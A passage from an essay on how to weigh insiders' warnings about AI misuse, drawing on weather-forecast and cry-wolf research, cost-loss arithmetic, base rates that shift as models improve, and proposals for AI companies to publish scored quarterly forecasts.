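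Experiments avoid that problem because researchers can assign false alarms at random. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had people in Britain play a ten-season game. Each season, players saw a forecast and chose how many of their 500 points to spend on protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some players got forecasts that exaggerated the risk. These players had false alarms in nearly half of the seasons, compared with about one in seven for players with accurate forecasts.

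Players who had seen many false alarms offered less for protection when they got a warning, but the forecast's stated probability had a much larger effect on their offers. Players who had experienced missed alarms offered more whether or not they got a warning. If people react to AI misuse in the same way, one serious attack that nobody predicted could make them overspend on protection for some time.

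Even a moderate cry-wolf effect could change when an insider should speak. Roulston and Smith also considered villagers who respond less often when the boy calls them for smaller risks. In the simplest version, the chance that a call brings help equals the boy's threshold for calling, so if he calls whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, each call has only a 10% chance of bringing help. Assuming every level of risk is equally common, his best threshold rises from 10% to about 59%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather.

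An insider who cares about being believed might therefore keep quiet about a 20% risk, even though the hospitals would want to know. Roulston and Smith propose that forecasters publish the probability and let each listener apply their own threshold. The hospitals could then buy backups when the probability reaches 5% and monitoring when it reaches 15%, without the executive having to decide for them.

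There is some evidence that people respond better to warnings that include a probability. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), people were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability. In a similar game, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate* found that probabilities were better than flat recommendations at persuading people to take unusual precautions, because the false certainty of a flat warning made it more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Flat recommendations were better at persuading people to carry on as normal, and giving both together captured most of the benefits of each.

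A tornado warning expires within hours, and everyone can see whether the tornado came. Vague warnings about AI are harder to check, so the public may lose trust in them only gradually.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. Of the 1,000 hospital groups, 240 received warnings, and 60 of those would have had a shutdown. Suppose precautions prevent half of the 60. Warnings will then have come before 30 of 70 shutdowns (43%) and 210 of 930 quiet years (23%), so anyone who later studies the record will calculate a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Without the precautions, the ratio for the executive's warnings would have been 3. If precautions had prevented all 60, a warning would appear to guarantee a quiet year.

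This is a serious problem for anyone who judges insiders by their past warnings, because the records of insiders whom people listen to are probably better than they look. But an insider could use the same argument to excuse any failed prediction, so we need a way to test it.

The best test is how often groups that ignored the executive's warnings had a shutdown. If the base rate is 10% and the warnings have a likelihood ratio of 3, about 25% of these groups should have had one. If only 10% did, the warnings contained no information, and prevention can't explain the years without shutdowns. The comparison isn't perfect, because groups that ignore warnings may also have worse security.

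Nobody can run this test on a warning to the whole world. But prevention usually leaves traces, such as blocked attacks or the software flaws that developers fixed after Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview. If nobody acted on a warning, prevention can't explain why the predicted surge didn't happen.

Insiders can also avoid the problem by making two forecasts, one assuming that people take a particular precaution and one assuming that they don't. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for a related reason. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official choose a policy unless she also knows how the policy would change that chance. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, but the insider won't know in advance which one.

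### When the past is a poor guide

A base rate of 10% may be badly out of date because it reflects attacks by people using last year's models, and the assessor should allow for that. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the old rate still holds and a 20% chance that better models have tripled it to 30%. Her starting point is then 14% instead of 10%, and a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises it to 33% instead of 25%.

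This moderate change shows why rapid progress doesn't make base rates useless. To reach 50% before hearing any warning, she would have to be sure that the risk had grown fivefold in a year. Losses from cybercrime haven't grown nearly that fast, even though forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI models would improve.

If she has already raised her base rate because models are getting better, and that is the executive's only reason for alarm, the likelihood ratio for his warning should be close to 1, so the warning should barely change her estimate.

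Some changes should lead the assessor to discard the record and start again. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing concrete triggers in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without help. For the hospitals, a trigger might be the first confirmed case of AI agents shutting down a hospital without a person directing them. Choosing triggers in advance stops the assessor from discarding the record whenever a new model comes out, and from relying on it after it has stopped being relevant.

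### Whether to wait for more evidence

Often only an attack would settle a question about misuse. Someone who insists on proof that terrorists can use AI to cause an epidemic may not get it until an epidemic has begun.

But the cost-loss rule can justify acting without proof. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £1 billion loss, the threshold is a 0.1% chance of that loss, so the hospitals' government should act even on some risks that will almost certainly not come true this year. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a set of commitments that AI companies can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes a similar approach. It applies the precautionary principle where data is too poor for a complete assessment, and companies that adopt it are expected to extrapolate current trends when they look for risks.

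Very low thresholds let through more warnings than anyone can afford to act on. A government that would spend £1 million on any 0.1% risk of losing £1 billion could end up with thousands of such projects. It also has to ask whether each precaution would prevent the loss, which warnings about catastrophes often don't address.

Waiting can be sensible when more evidence will come soon and the expected losses from delay are small. Suppose the hospitals could postpone the monitoring for three months to see whether the predicted attacks begin elsewhere. At a yearly risk of 25%, the chance of a shutdown in those three months is about 7%, so waiting would lead to an average of £69,000 in avoidable losses. It would save them the £150,000 price of the monitoring only if the new evidence showed that they didn't need it. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 46%, which seems too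 high to expect from three months of news.

A quiet period is also a poor reason to keep waiting to act. Ruapehu, another New Zealand volcano, had only two minor eruptions during the years that Ardid and colleagues studied, and nobody was hurt. Over that period, precautions would have cost more than doing nothing. But visitors had still been at risk, and the researchers warn that risk can build up during a long run of apparent success.

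### What insiders could publish

The assessor had to guess most of her numbers because insiders don't publish them. An AI company could help most by publishing the same few forecasts every quarter, whether or not it is worried. One might be the probability that a particular kind of attack will happen within a year, with a rule for deciding whether it did. Outsiders would then have a record of the company's reassuring forecasts as well as its warnings, and after enough quarters they could calculate how often it raised the alarm before quiet years.

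Companies that follow the EU code already have to make forecasts of this kind. For each risk they divide into tiers, they must estimate when one of their models will exceed the highest tier reached by any of their models so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the document containing these estimates within five business days of confirming it.

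Outsiders could score these estimates if the companies published them. But the estimates cover only capability, which insiders already predict best, so the companies would have to add forecasts of use and harm. The companies could ask banks or hospitals to help choose the questions, since those organizations will have the data to answer them.

Companies could also say which parts of a warning rest on private evidence and which parts anyone could have inferred from public trends. If several companies sign a letter, each could give its own probability before seeing the others'. The hospitals would learn much more from a hundred separate estimates, even from companies that read the same reports, than from a hundred signatures under one sentence.

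Some evidence has to stay secret because describing it could help attackers or competitors. A company could still give a forecast with a deadline to a regulator or an independent auditor, who would publish it and the result after the deadline. Sarma and colleagues argue that the people who check forecasts should be independent of the organizations the forecasts are about. This applies especially when a company sells protection against the attacks it forecasts.
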